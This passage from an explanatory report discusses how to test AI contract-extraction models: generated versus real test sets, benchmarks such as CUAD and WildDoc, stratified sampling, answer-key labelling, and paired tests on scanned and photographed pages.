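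The generated questions also failed to reveal a weakness in the search component. A system that retrieved only one passage was clearly worse than the others at putting useful passages first on most human question sets, but about as good on generated questions, probably because the language model had written each question from a single document. Average tau on this measure was only 0.08. Similarly, if a generator always puts a contract's renewal date in one clause, its tests could fail to distinguish a model that reads the whole contract from one that reads only that clause.

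*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) examined tests for search systems, which consist of queries and judgements of which passages are relevant. The study used 51 queries written by people and 31 written by language models, and people and GPT-4 both judged the passages. Most systems scored higher on the generated queries, and higher still when GPT-4 judged the passages.

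The researchers then used a statistical model to separate these effects. On mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages are ranked near the top, GPT-4's judgements added 0.069 to the score of a traditional search system. Systems built on GPT models gained a further 0.032. On a second measure of ranking quality, the general increase was 0.207, and the extra gain for GPT-based systems was 0.018, which could be due to chance.

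The generated tests were therefore less accurate for absolute scores than for comparisons between systems, and their rankings had moderate to high correlations with those from fully human tests. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias may matter less for comparing systems than for measuring absolute performance. An extra 0.032 could still decide between two close systems if only one used GPT. The evidence also comes from a single collection.

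### Generated faults and conflicts

Some tests add generated faults to real material. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice when the passages they receive contradict each other. A contract system faces the same problem when a contract and its amendment give different renewal dates. Only 27 of the 309 conflicts in the test occurred naturally, and a language model helped create the other 282.

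On average, models recognised 36.0% of natural conflicts and 32.2% of generated ones. The share of answers that followed every instruction differed by less than half a percentage point between the two kinds. Miao and colleagues call the two kinds equivalent on these measures, but they had decided in advance to count any difference of up to 20 points as equivalent. The 13 models' recognition rates ranged from 18.5% to 44.3%, so an error of 20 points could move a model from near the top to near the bottom.

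The comparison also measures average difficulty, not how the models rank. With 27 natural cases, the margin of error for one model's score is about 18 points, too wide to rank the models reliably. Models also scored about 14 points lower on the generated conflicts than on the natural ones when measured by how much of an answer the passages supported.

In *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about whether generated mistakes rank programs in the same order as real ones. They fine-tuned a language model, TableEG, to put realistic mistakes into clean tables, such as a film length of 521 minutes. They compared how well three programs found generated and real mistakes. The table gives each program's F1 on generated mistakes, then on real ones.

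| Dataset | Raha | Holistic | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Movie | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Company | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.25 |
| Marketing | 0.59 / 0.36 | Did not finish | 0.06 / 0.08 |

The order was the same for both kinds of mistake in every dataset, even on Marketing, where the generated test greatly overstated Raha's score. But Raha was so far ahead that it would probably have come first even on a crude test. TableEG had also learned from real mistakes in 12 datasets, including Flight, and many developers of document generators have no such collection.

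A recent comparison from outside document processing shows how an easy generated test can hide differences between models. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether code for computer chips was correct. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 generated ones (1.8%). The generated bugs changed a single operator or comparison, while most of the real ones were in plausible-looking code written by language models.

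The models rejected correct code at nearly the same rate in both conditions (22% and 21%), as expected, because the correct code was the same. On the generated test, the 12 models missed nine bugs in total, fewer than one each on average, so the test could hardly show which model was best at catching bugs.

*4DCodeBench* (Shen, Kovačič and colleagues, 2026) tests models on reproducing videos by writing programs that build and animate the scene. One metric is the share of questions about each scene that the reconstruction satisfies. On 100 generated scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.90 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.88. On 100 real videos, they scored 0.85 and 0.78. The generated scenes ranked the two models in the same order as the real videos but hid most of the gap between them.

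### What generated tests do well

A generated test is good for catching regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. The supplier runs both versions on the same 2,000 contracts and looks at those that only one version gets right. Suppose the new version gets 45 contracts wrong that the old one got right, and 15 right that the old one got wrong. The score falls from 97% to 95.5%. If the versions were equally good and the contracts independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

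Comparing versions of one system avoids some of the problems of comparing systems from different suppliers, as the first experiment by van Elburg and colleagues suggests. A lower score is a reason to investigate before release, even if nobody knows how large the drop would be on real contracts. All 45 losses might come from one template, which would help the supplier find the fault. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, because the new version could have become worse at something the generator never produces. A higher score may mean little if the supplier has just trained the model on more output from the same generator.

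A generated test can also isolate one skill. The supplier could make pairs of contracts with the same parties, layout and typeface, where one states the renewal date and the other requires the reader to calculate it. If the model got 99% of the first kind right and 80% of the second, the calculation would be the likely cause. In the buyer's own files, the contracts that require a calculation might also be the oldest and worst scanned, so the same difference in scores would be hard to explain.

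Exact answers also help when comparing models. Shen and colleagues used generated scenes because a simulator, unlike real video, records the true shape and position of every object in each frame. This let them measure errors in shape and movement separately.

Generated tests are also useful for rare cases. Miao and colleagues found only 12 natural cases in their collected material in which the passages lacked the necessary information, so they created 215 more. If an unusual renewal clause appears in one contract in 200, a random sample of 300 real files will contain one or two examples. A generator can produce 200 examples in different layouts. If the model fails on most of them, the buyer has found a weakness that her sample would probably have missed. If it gets them all right, she knows that it can handle the generator's version of the clause, which may be easier than what lawyers write.

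The supplier should report the score on such clauses separately, because otherwise they would affect the overall score far more than their share of the buyer's files warrants.

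## Testing on real contracts

Even if a generated test ranks the suppliers correctly, it may leave out problems in the buyer's own contracts. Generators tend to write standard clauses, in full and in one place, inside a single complete document, but real contracts often differ from this pattern.

Negotiation can change a template's wording. A template may say that the contract renews every year, but the other side's lawyers may change the clause so that it renews only if both parties agree in writing. Amendments are often in separate files, so a model that receives only the original contract may return a date that no longer applies.

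Readers may also have to look elsewhere in a contract for definitions. A renewal clause may refer to the "Initial Term", which is defined on another page, while a schedule calls the same period the "Term". *ConReader* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found definitions in 355 of 510 public contracts. Drafting errors are common too. Spellbook, a company that sells contract software, checked more than 3,000 agreements that public companies had filed with the US securities regulator and found drafting issues in 60% of them (Carolino, 2026, *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*).

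Some contracts are incomplete. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes a question about a manufacturer's duty that nobody could answer from the public copy of the contract, because the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. Clauses may also be absent or split across sections. In the 102 test contracts of CUAD, a public collection, 2,938 questions have no answer in the contract, and the other 1,244 have an average of about two marked passages each (2,643 in total).

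A supplier could add all of these problems to his generator, but he would have to think of each one and guess how often it occurs.

### Does a clean test give an upper bound?

Ahuja generated most of his financial paperwork because when a script chooses the values, the right answers are known. Some answer keys for real contracts contain mistakes. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* reports a review of disputed answers to questions built from CUAD contracts. The key was wrong or unsupported by the contract for six of the nine questions, compared with one of four questions about generated text. One key listed rights to user guides and technical manuals as not granted, although the contract explicitly granted rights to documentation. The reviewed questions were few and already in dispute, so these counts do not show how often such keys are wrong overall.

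Ahuja also argues that a model's score on generated documents is an upper bound on its performance with real filings, because generated documents are cleaner, with no scanning faults or broken tables. This is reasonable if nothing else differs. A model will rarely do better on a generated contract after someone adds stains and contradictory drafting but keeps the question and correct answer the same.

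However, the buyer's contracts are different documents from the supplier's, not damaged copies of them, and a generated test can be harder than real work. In Ahuja's reconciliation task, the model checks whether a closing balance follows from a list of transactions, and half of the cases contain a planted discrepancy. Suppose a model accepts every correct statement but detects only 60% of the discrepancies. It would score 80% on this test, but 98% on a firm's real statements if only 5% of them had a discrepancy.

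A faulty answer key can also make a model's score on generated documents lower than its true accuracy, as happened to two of Ahuja's models. Gan and colleagues' study of clinic letters provides another counterexample, because models trained on real letters did far better on real letters than on generated ones.

Ahuja used real filings for two other tasks, where accuracy was 96.4% for summarizing and 88.1% for comparing several documents. Accuracy on the generated tasks ranged from 79.9% for reconciliation to 100% for extracting fields. Comparing these figures doesn't test the bound because the tasks and scoring differed. For the real filings, a program checked only whether the quoted passages or numbers appeared in the source. Testing the bound would require running the same extraction task on real filings and scoring it against an answer key that people made by reading them.

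The buyer should therefore treat 97% as probably optimistic, but not as a ceiling.

### CUAD and ContractNLI

The best-known public test of contract extraction is *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). It uses 510 contracts of 25 types from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public database of company filings. Law students marked every passage that belonged to one of 41 clause types, such as governing law, expiration date and renewal term, for a total of 13,101 passages.

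The students trained for 70 to 100 hours, then followed more than 100 pages of written rules. Three other annotators checked each annotation. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that this work was worth over $2 million at $500 an hour, which helps explain why so many later tests reuse the same contracts.

The model must return the relevant passage, or nothing if the contract has none. The scoring program counts a match if the words shared by the model's passage and the marked one make up at least half of all the different words in the two. This rule suits a tool that shows passages to a lawyer, but not one that enters dates in a calendar, because a passage with the wrong year could still match.

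ContractNLI tests whether a model can classify a statement as supported by a contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. Every contract is paired with the same 17 statements, for example that one party may copy confidential information. The test set has 123 contracts and therefore 2,091 judgements, and the correct answer for 903 of them is "not mentioned".

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ContractNLI to test how much a model's answer depends on how the question is asked. It chose one statement for each of 30 contracts and asked each of ten models about it twelve times, sometimes showing the statement alone and sometimes with the other 16. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 86.7% of its answers correct, but it was right all twelve times on only 24 of the 30 statements.

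Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11 percentage points lower when the instructions asked for the chosen statement's label last instead of first, although with so few contracts the true drop could be anywhere from 1 to 23 points. The buyer should therefore test the model with the instructions and set of questions her firm will use every day.

### Thousands of questions about 102 contracts

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on CUAD's test set. It gives the size of the set as 4,128 questions, although 41 questions about each of 102 contracts make 4,182. About 70% of the questions have no matching clause, so a program that always replied "no related clause" would be right about 70% of the time. F1 does not reward this, because it does not count correct "no related clause" replies.

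GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.641 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.497. Yet Gemini rarely missed a clause completely, wrongly replying that there was none in 1.1% of cases, compared with 7.1% for GPT-4.1. Its weakness was returning text when no clause matched. Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but it can be estimated from the F1 and F2 scores they give for each model (F2 is a version of F1 that puts more weight on recall). By this estimate, Gemini returned text for nearly half of the questions without a matching clause, and GPT-4.1 for about a fifth.

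Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, measured this error directly in an older model, a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on CUAD. He set its thresholds aiming to find 90% of the marked passages. On the test contracts, the model found 82.2% of them, but it also returned text for 45.4% of the questions with no answer (1,335 of 2,938). That text made up 64% of what a lawyer would have had to read.

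The table shows five of the 41 clause types. A false alarm means that the model returned text for a contract without the clause.

| Clause type | Test contracts with / without it | Marked passages found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal term | 26 / 76 | 96.8% | 21.1% |
| Notice period to terminate renewal | 16 / 86 | 77.8% | 12.8% |
| Expiration date | 78 / 24 | 88.0% | 20.8% |
| Minimum commitment | 32 / 70 | 80.7% | 100% |
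| Source code escrow | 1 / 101 | 0% | 0% |

The model found nearly all the renewal terms. But in 1,000 contracts with the same proportions, it would also return text for about 157 that had no renewal term. If all 2,000 of the supplier's test contracts have a renewal date, his test cannot reveal such errors. The last row shows why the buyer needs both rates. The model never returned any text for source code escrow, so it raised no false alarms, but it also missed all five marked passages in the one contract that had them.

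These rates come from one old model, with thresholds that favoured finding too much over missing clauses. The model could not reach the 90% target for 12 clause types, so Tekin used the lowest available threshold for those. The project had also used the test file earlier, so this was not a clean test on unseen data.

Tekin's margins of error illustrate why the number of contracts matters more than the number of questions. All 41 questions about one contract share its drafting, length and quirks. To allow for this, he drew 102 contracts at random from the test set, with repeats, and recalculated the scores using all the questions about each. Over 1,000 such draws, the 95% range for the share of passages found was 78.8% to 85.5%. The formula for independent items would give a range less than half as wide because it ignores the design effect. The two methods differed much less for false alarms.

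Each contract provides only one data point on a single question, such as the renewal term. CUAD's test set has 26 contracts that test whether a model can find renewal terms and 16 that test notice periods. Only nine of the 41 clause types have at least 30 test contracts with the clause and 30 without it. Even a perfect score on a small group is weak evidence. For example, the model raised no false alarms on the 19 contracts without a governing-law clause, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

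### From one contract collection to another

In 2022, Xu and colleagues tested whether models trained on CUAD would work on a second collection, Contract Discovery. They scored the models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and has a maximum of 100. The table shows the scores for four of their models.

| Model | CUAD test set | Contract Discovery test set |
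|---|---|---|
| ConReader | 47.2 | 15.9 |
| Longformer | 45.8 | 3.8 |
| RoBERTa | 43.2 | 14.8 |
| BERT | 31.2 | 4.7 |

Longformer came second on CUAD and last on Contract Discovery, so a buyer who relied on the first ranking could have chosen very badly.

The scores fell only partly because the contracts were new. Contract Discovery's 21 clause types differ substantially from CUAD's, so the models also faced questions they had not trained on. Its annotators marked longer passages too, and Xu and colleagues loosened the scoring to allow for that. A test of the source's effect alone would need the same clause types, marked under the same rules, in both collections. The models are also small by current standards and learned the task from 408 contracts. Today's general models can follow a written description of a new clause type, so the size of these drops is mainly of historical interest.

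### Testing on recent filings

A public contract may have been in a model's training data, so a good score could come partly from memory. One remedy is to use contracts that companies filed after the model's training ended. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, collected 119 contracts from EDGAR, 87 filed in 2026, 31 in 2025 and one in 2024. They hid one important clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Six models then chose among four possible versions of what the parties had agreed.

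The models chose correctly 87% of the time, and each scored between 84% and 92%. Training for two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended in August 2025, before 112 of the contracts were filed. On those 112, they scored 91.1% and 88.4%, the same as their overall rates, so memory of those filings cannot explain the result.

However, a new filing can follow an old template, so choosing recent filings does not control for familiar wording. The models recovered 98% of the hidden clauses in promissory notes, which are highly standardised, but only 61% of indemnification clauses. In a separate experiment with three other contracts, models averaged 88% when given the rest of the contract and 68% when given only its title. Guessing would have scored 25%, so much of the score came from familiarity with what such contracts usually say.

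The same knowledge can mislead a model when the parties have agreed to something unusual. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the market or legal default, and 59.8% of the time when it went against the default. These figures are approximate because another model sorted the clauses into the two groups. The task is also harder than extraction, where the model can read the clause, so the 59.8% figure does not predict how well a model would find an unusual renewal date.

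But the result does suggest looking for errors in unusual clauses. A generator that uses a language model to write contracts will probably favour the usual clauses, which are also the ones other models expect.

Fifteen of the 119 contracts accounted for about 75% of the wrong answers, and all six models failed on the same five. Without those fifteen, the average score would have been about 96% instead of 87%. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models, so a small sample can produce a misleading score if it includes too many or too few difficult contracts.

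A model also wrote the questions and the answer options. It was not one of the six tested, and leaving out the tested model most closely related to it barely changed the average. The test combines real contracts with generated questions, and a contract's filing date doesn't make the questions more like those a lawyer would ask.

### Planted flaws and real drafting errors

In some tests, models look for mistakes in a contract instead of extracting facts from it. Serious mistakes are rare, so test designers may be tempted to add them deliberately. Spellbook classed only 2.5% of the errors it found as high-risk, meaning that they significantly changed the agreement to at least one party's disadvantage.

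*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant flaws in contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI. The flaws fell into ten categories, such as missing information, misused terms and contradictions between sections. A Gemini model then reviewed each flaw and discarded those it did not rate as strong and meaningful. This produced more than 7,500 altered contracts. Three language-technology researchers checked a portion of the flaws and accepted 98.6% of them. A lawyer confirmed that the categories were realistic but did not check the individual flaws.

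The simplest task required the model only to detect whether a contract contained a flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90% of the altered CUAD contracts in most categories. But its precision was below 50%, and the published scores imply that it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered ones.

The test counts an unaltered contract as free of flaws. If drafting issues are nearly as common as Spellbook found, many of the originals contain drafting errors, and some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct.

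*ContractScrub*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers the final check that lawyers make before signing, for misused definitions, wrong cross-references and inconsistent language. Only one model found more than 60% of the errors on average across the categories. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that uses the benchmark, reports that it has 3,014 items in 44 contracts, or about 69 per contract.

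Experienced lawyers drafted the contracts by hand to cover different categories of error. The errors therefore appear to be planted, as in CLAUSE, but by people who know real agreements. A model's score on these contracts does not show how many accidental errors it would find.

The scores on the two benchmarks do not show whether the lawyers' errors or the language model's are harder to find. ContractScrub measures the share of errors that a model finds in a whole contract, while the simplest CLAUSE task requires one yes-or-no answer. The benchmarks also tested different models. CLAUSE has a weakness that ContractScrub avoids, because a language model decided both which flaws to create and which to keep. Roy Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that this model's abilities influenced the flaws, and that problems in real contracts can interact. For example, an unclear definition may cause a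 contradiction twenty pages later.

Success at finding planted problems may not carry over to ordinary contract review either. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Shin (2026) found that his model's skill at spotting planted problems in Japanese contracts did not transfer to checklists drawn from official commentary. The model covered 24% of the checklist points, while Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5%.

### Why public filings are a narrow sample

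EDGAR holds only certain types of contract, mainly those that matter most to the business, from companies that must report to the US regulator. Hendrycks and colleagues describe these contracts as more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general. They also contain many clauses that are rare elsewhere. A firm that mostly handles short service agreements with small suppliers has quite different documents.

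It is hard to predict whether the buyer's contracts will be easier or harder than the public filings. Their wording may be simpler, but many of her files are scans, while EDGAR provides clean electronic text. Companies may also black out confidential terms in the public copies, leaving gaps that her copies do not have. Xu and colleagues note that these redactions appear in CUAD as asterisks, underscores or blank spaces.

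CUAD has been public since 2021, so recent models have probably seen its contracts and perhaps its answers. Tekin could not establish exactly which contracts his model had trained on, even though its developer had published a description of the model. ContractEval and CLAUSE both use CUAD contracts, so good results on both would not be evidence from two independent samples.

Private contracts avoid most of these problems. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) used ten real procurement contracts with identifying details removed, and based its checks on the kind of written review guide that law firms use. Ten contracts are too few for a reliable score, but the buyer can use the same approach on more contracts.

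### Drawing and labelling a private sample

The buyer should start with a complete list of the agreements she will draw from, called a sampling frame. The contract database may be incomplete, since people tend to enter tidy, recent agreements and leave old scans in folders, so she should check it against another record, such as the list of suppliers the firm pays. Each entry should be a whole agreement with its amendments and schedules, because the right renewal date may depend on all of them. If the model will receive files one at a time in daily use, it should receive them that way in the test. She should remove any agreement that she or the model's supplier used to adjust the model or its instructions.

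Next, she divides the list into groups (strata) that she expects to differ in difficulty, and draws agreements at random from each. Drawing equal numbers gives her enough of the rare, difficult kinds, but she must then weight each group's score by how common that group is when she calculates the overall score. The table shows invented results for a firm with 1,000 agreements.

| Stratum | Agreements on file | Sampled | Correct |
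|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own form, never amended | 600 | 50 | 49 (98%) |
| Other side's form, never amended | 300 | 50 | 43 (86%) |
| Amended at least once | 100 | 50 | 35 (70%) |

The model got 127 of the 150 sampled agreements right, or 84.7%. Weighted by each stratum's share of the agreements on file, its accuracy is 0.6 × 98% + 0.3 × 86% + 0.1 × 70% = 91.6%. The results by stratum may be more useful than either total, since the firm could let the model handle its own standard form and have a person read every amended agreement. How many agreements to sample from each stratum depends on what the firm has to decide.

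Before anyone labels the sample, she should write down what counts as the right answer. For renewal dates, the rule has to settle at least these points:

- whether the date is the last day of the current term or the first day of the next
- which date to record when an agreement has renewed several times already
- whether a later amendment overrides the original when it is unclear which clause it replaces
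- what to record when the agreement does not renew, and what to record when a missing page makes the date impossible to determine

The rule needs separate answers for "no renewal" and "page missing", because a model that replies "no renewal" when a page is missing has made a mistake that could cost the firm money. Two lawyers can try the rule on about ten agreements outside the sample and revise it where they disagree. It should then stay fixed, since changing it in response to the model's output would favour the model.

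The two lawyers then label every sampled contract independently, without seeing the model's answers, which might influence them. A third lawyer settles any disagreements. The buyer should record how often the first two disagreed, because a high rate means that the rule is unclear or the contracts are ambiguous. If they disagreed on 12 of 150 contracts, for instance, a difference of one or two points between models' scores would mean little until someone had examined those 12.

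The answer key will still contain some errors. If the lawyers recheck only the agreements that the model seems to have got wrong, every correction they make to the key raises the model's score. They also miss cases where the model repeats a mistake in the key, as one of Ahuja's models did. They should therefore also recheck a random selection of the answers marked correct, without knowing how any of the answers were marked.

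Confidentiality may limit how she can run the test. Liu and colleagues note that law firms are wary of sending documents to outside servers because of their duties to clients. It is safest to run the supplier's model on the firm's own machines. If that is impossible, the supplier should agree in writing not to keep the files or train on them, and the firm should check whether its contracts allow it to share the files.

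Removing names is another option, but it can change the task. A poor tool may delete dates as well, or replace one company with two different placeholders so that the parties no longer match. The buyer can check for this by running the model on a few agreements with and without the names removed, on a machine approved for the originals. Whichever option she chooses, the answer key should stay with the firm. Once the supplier has used the sample to improve the model, she will need new agreements for the next test.

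## Testing on scans and photographs

A model tested on the buyer's own files may do worse on scanned contracts than on electronic ones. That would not prove scanning caused the difference, because the scanned contracts may also be the oldest and have the most unusual drafting. To measure the effect of scanning, she needs to test the model on the same contracts in both forms.

### What capture does to a page

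A scanner or camera turns a page into a grid of pixels, and small print is hard to read if there are too few of them. At 300 dots per inch, a digit in 10-point type is about 30 pixels tall. At 100 dots per inch, it is about 10 pixels tall, and a 3 starts to look like an 8. Compressing the file removes more detail.

Other damage changes the shape of the page. If someone holds the phone at an angle, the far edge looks shorter and parallel lines of text converge (perspective skew). Near the spine of a bound volume, the lines curve. Many models divide a page into regions before reading the text, and a bent line can make them split a clause between regions or join it to a neighbouring clause.

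Light causes a third kind of damage. A shadow lowers the contrast on part of the page, and glare from a lamp can hide words completely. A photograph of a screen often has wavy bands, called moiré patterns, because the camera's pixels do not line up with the screen's.

The resulting errors can look normal. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* shows a model changing the year in a contract's effective date when the page was damaged, although it had read the year correctly on the clean version.

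### Simulated damage and physical damage

A filter is a program that imitates such damage on a clean image. It is cheap and repeatable, but it tests only the damage its author thought of, at the strength the author chose. For example, PureDocBench has a set of filters for experiments that tilts a page by at most 4 degrees, even at full strength. A page photographed in a hurry with a phone can easily be tilted more. If a model was trained with the same filter, its training also included the kind of damage used in the test, as happened in the study by Guan and colleagues.

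PureDocBench has both a filtered and a physically captured version of every page, so the two can be compared directly. The physical versions are phone photographs of printouts, photocopies and screens, plus screenshots compressed by social media. The overall score is the average of the text, formula and table scores, each out of 100. Across 58 models, the filters lowered the overall score by 3.3 points on average, and physical capture lowered it by 11.6.

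| Model | Clean | Filtered | Physically captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.0 | 72.9 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |

A stronger filter could lower the average score further, but the models that lost the most on filtered pages would not necessarily be those that lost the most on physical ones. Claude Opus 5's score fell more on filtered pages than on physical ones, while TeleOCR's fell more than twice as much on physical pages as on filtered ones. TeleOCR ranked first on clean pages, second on filtered pages and eighth on physical pages.

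Some of the drop in scores on captured pages is unavoidable. Two reviewers found 83 captured pages, mostly long ones, on which they could not reliably read the text. Leaving those pages out raised the scores of 51 models on captured pages by 2.3 points on average, so most of the drop occurred on pages that people could read.

### How to run a paired test

In a paired test, the same documents appear in two conditions. The buyer could run one as follows.

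1. Choose contracts that exist as electronic files and whose renewal dates the firm's lawyers have already recorded. Convert the files to page images. Otherwise the model might use text stored inside the electronic file, which a photograph does not have.
2. Print the pages at full size on a good printer.
3. Scan or photograph the printouts with the devices that people use for the firm's real files. If there are several methods, assign pages to them at random, so that the hardest contracts do not all end up in one group.
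4. Keep the recorded dates as the correct answers for both versions.
5. Ask someone who has not seen the answers to read the dates from the captured pages. Retake a picture if the photographer cut off a corner by mistake, but keep ugly pictures that a person can read.
6. Run the same version of the model, with the same instructions, on both sets and compare the results page by page.

If unreadable scans are common in daily work, the buyer should test them separately. When a date is unreadable, the model should report that. A model that guesses instead is dangerous, even if it sometimes guesses correctly.

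The wording, layout, question and answer are the same in both conditions, so a consistent difference in the results must come from printing and capture. Some models answer the same page differently from run to run. Running the model twice on the electronic pages shows how many answers change for that reason alone.

The test cannot show how the model handles new wording or layouts, because it contains none. Fresh printouts also lack things that the buyer's old files may have, such as handwritten notes, stamps and damage from repeated photocopying.

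### A worked example with 200 pages

Suppose the buyer photographs one printed page from each of 200 contracts. These invented results show how many renewal dates the model finds.

| | Right on the photograph | Wrong on the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the electronic page** | 164 | 26 |
| **Wrong on the electronic page** | 4 | 6 |

The model gets 190 of the 200 electronic pages right (95%) and 168 of the photographs right (84%), a drop of 11 points. The result is the same in both conditions for 170 pages, so only the other 30 provide evidence about the effect of photographing the pages. Of those, the model got 26 wrong only on the photograph and 4 wrong only on the electronic page. If photographing the pages made no difference, each of the 30 would be equally likely to go wrong in either condition, and a split this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

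The margin of error on the drop also depends on those two counts:

margin = 1.96 × √(26 + 4 − (26 − 4)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 5.1 percentage points

The true drop is therefore probably between 6 and 16 points. If the test had used 200 electronic pages and photographs of 200 different pages, the same two scores would give the drop a margin of error of 5.9 points, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets would also distort the result.

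The buyer should then look at the 26 pages. If 18 of them have glare over the date, better lighting may solve most of the problem. If the 26 pages have nothing obvious in common, she may need another model. She should check the counts of new errors and new correct answers even when the score does not change, because 12 of each would cancel out even though capture had changed the result on 24 pages.

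Photographing each page four times would show how much the result depends on the photograph, but the repeated photographs would not be independent, so the sample size would still be 200 contracts.

### WildDoc

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *WildDoc*, ran this kind of test on a large scale. They printed documents from three public question-answering benchmarks and photographed each one four times, for a total of more than 12,000 photographs. The photographers varied the place, lighting and angle, the folds and bends in the paper, and effects such as blur and shadow. The test reused the benchmarks' existing questions and answers.

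Inspectors first looked for photographs that had missing parts or did not follow the planned set-up, and in a second round they checked that the answer was still readable. People then answered 1,000 questions from DocVQA, one of the three benchmarks. They got 97.2% right on the photographs and 98.1% on the originals, so the photographs had lost very little of the information people needed.

Models' scores fell much more. On DocVQA, which is scored out of 100 with partial credit for near misses, GPT-4o fell from 91.5 on the originals to 63.2 on the photographs. InternVL2.5-78B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 95.4 on the originals, but on the photographs InternVL2.5-78B scored 69.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.3. A buyer who saw only the original scores would have had no reason to choose one over the other.

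Newer models replaced all of these long ago, so the size of the drops is now mainly of historical interest. The DocVQA originals also include scans, so the drop there is partly from a scan to a photograph rather than from a perfect page to a damaged one.

Wang and colleagues also report a consistency score, which is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on all four photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 80.3 on the DocVQA photographs, but its consistency score was 63.1. If its errors on the four photographs had been independent, its consistency score would have been about 42 (0.803 to the fourth power). The model therefore tended to fail on the same questions across photographs, but whether it answered many other questions correctly depended on the photograph.

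If two photographs of the same page produce different dates, the buyer should have a person read the page. Matching dates are weaker evidence, because the model may have made the same mistake twice.

The same Qwen model scored 20.9 points lower on photographs of bent paper and 8.3 points lower on photographs of a screen. GPT-4o scored 34.7 and 9.1 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the small loss on screens to training, because developers already had good simulations and large collections of such images. These figures do not isolate the effect of each cause, however, because one photograph can combine a bend with a shadow and an odd angle.

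### Real5-OmniDocBench

A newer benchmark, *Real5-OmniDocBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), separates the kinds of capture more clearly. It reproduces all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench, a public set with checked transcriptions, under five conditions: scanned, bent or crumpled, photographed on a screen, photographed under difficult lighting, and photographed at an angle. Cui, Zhou and colleagues published the resulting 6,775 images in March 2026 and later used them to test newer models.

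They printed at 1,200 dots per inch and used phones from Apple, Xiaomi and OPPO. To find bad captures, they ran several models and flagged the pages on which all of them failed. People then inspected the images and retook the unreadable ones. They also corrected the orientation of sideways and upside-down images, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can handle a page scanned the wrong way up.

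*Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for many of the same models on the digital originals. The overall score combines text, formulas and tables, as in PureDocBench.

| Model | Digital originals | Scans | Photographs at an angle | Average of the five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
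| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.2 | 89.4 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 91.9 | 92.1 | 77.5 | 85.5 |
| MinerU2.5 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 87.0 | 86.2 | 63.0 | 74.0 |
| PP-StructureV3 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 38.0 | 64.5 |

The digital and captured scores come from different teams, so only differences of more than a point or so are informative. Scanning lowered no model's score by more than about 2 points, but photographing pages at an angle lowered PP-StructureV3's by almost 49. The scores of the two general-purpose models, Gemini and Qwen, barely fell on average.

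Most of the newer general models in the benchmark also averaged about 89, including Gemini 3 Pro (89.2) and Kimi K2.5 (89.1), but GPT-5.2 averaged 78.7. DeepSeek-OCR 2, which specialises in documents, scored 89.6 on scans but 61.3 on pages at an angle. Its most comparable score on digital pages is 90.3, but that comes from a later version of OmniDocBench with 1,651 pages, so the two sets of pages are not exactly the same.

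PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 has the highest score in the benchmark's own comparison, 93.2. In October 2026, *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (Xia, Li and colleagues) reported 93.6 for a new model, OvisOCR3, whose scores in its best and worst conditions differed by less than a point. The report also lists scores for recent general models, including GLM-5.3-Flash (90.8), Kimi K2.6 (89.8) and Qwen3.8-Max (86.9). Qwen3.8-Max scored 91.8 on scans but 80.6 on photographs of screens, so even a recent model's average can partly hide a weakness in one condition.

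The buyer should therefore compare models on documents that were scanned or photographed the way hers were. A poor score on tilted photographs matters little if nearly all her files come from an office scanner, but it could rule a model out if suppliers send pictures from their phones.

### A second team's photographs of the same pages

Li and colleagues also made their own captured version of OmniDocBench, called Wild-OmniDocBench. They folded, bent and crumpled printed pages and photographed them under different lighting, and photographed other pages displayed on computer and phone screens. Several models have scores on both captured versions.

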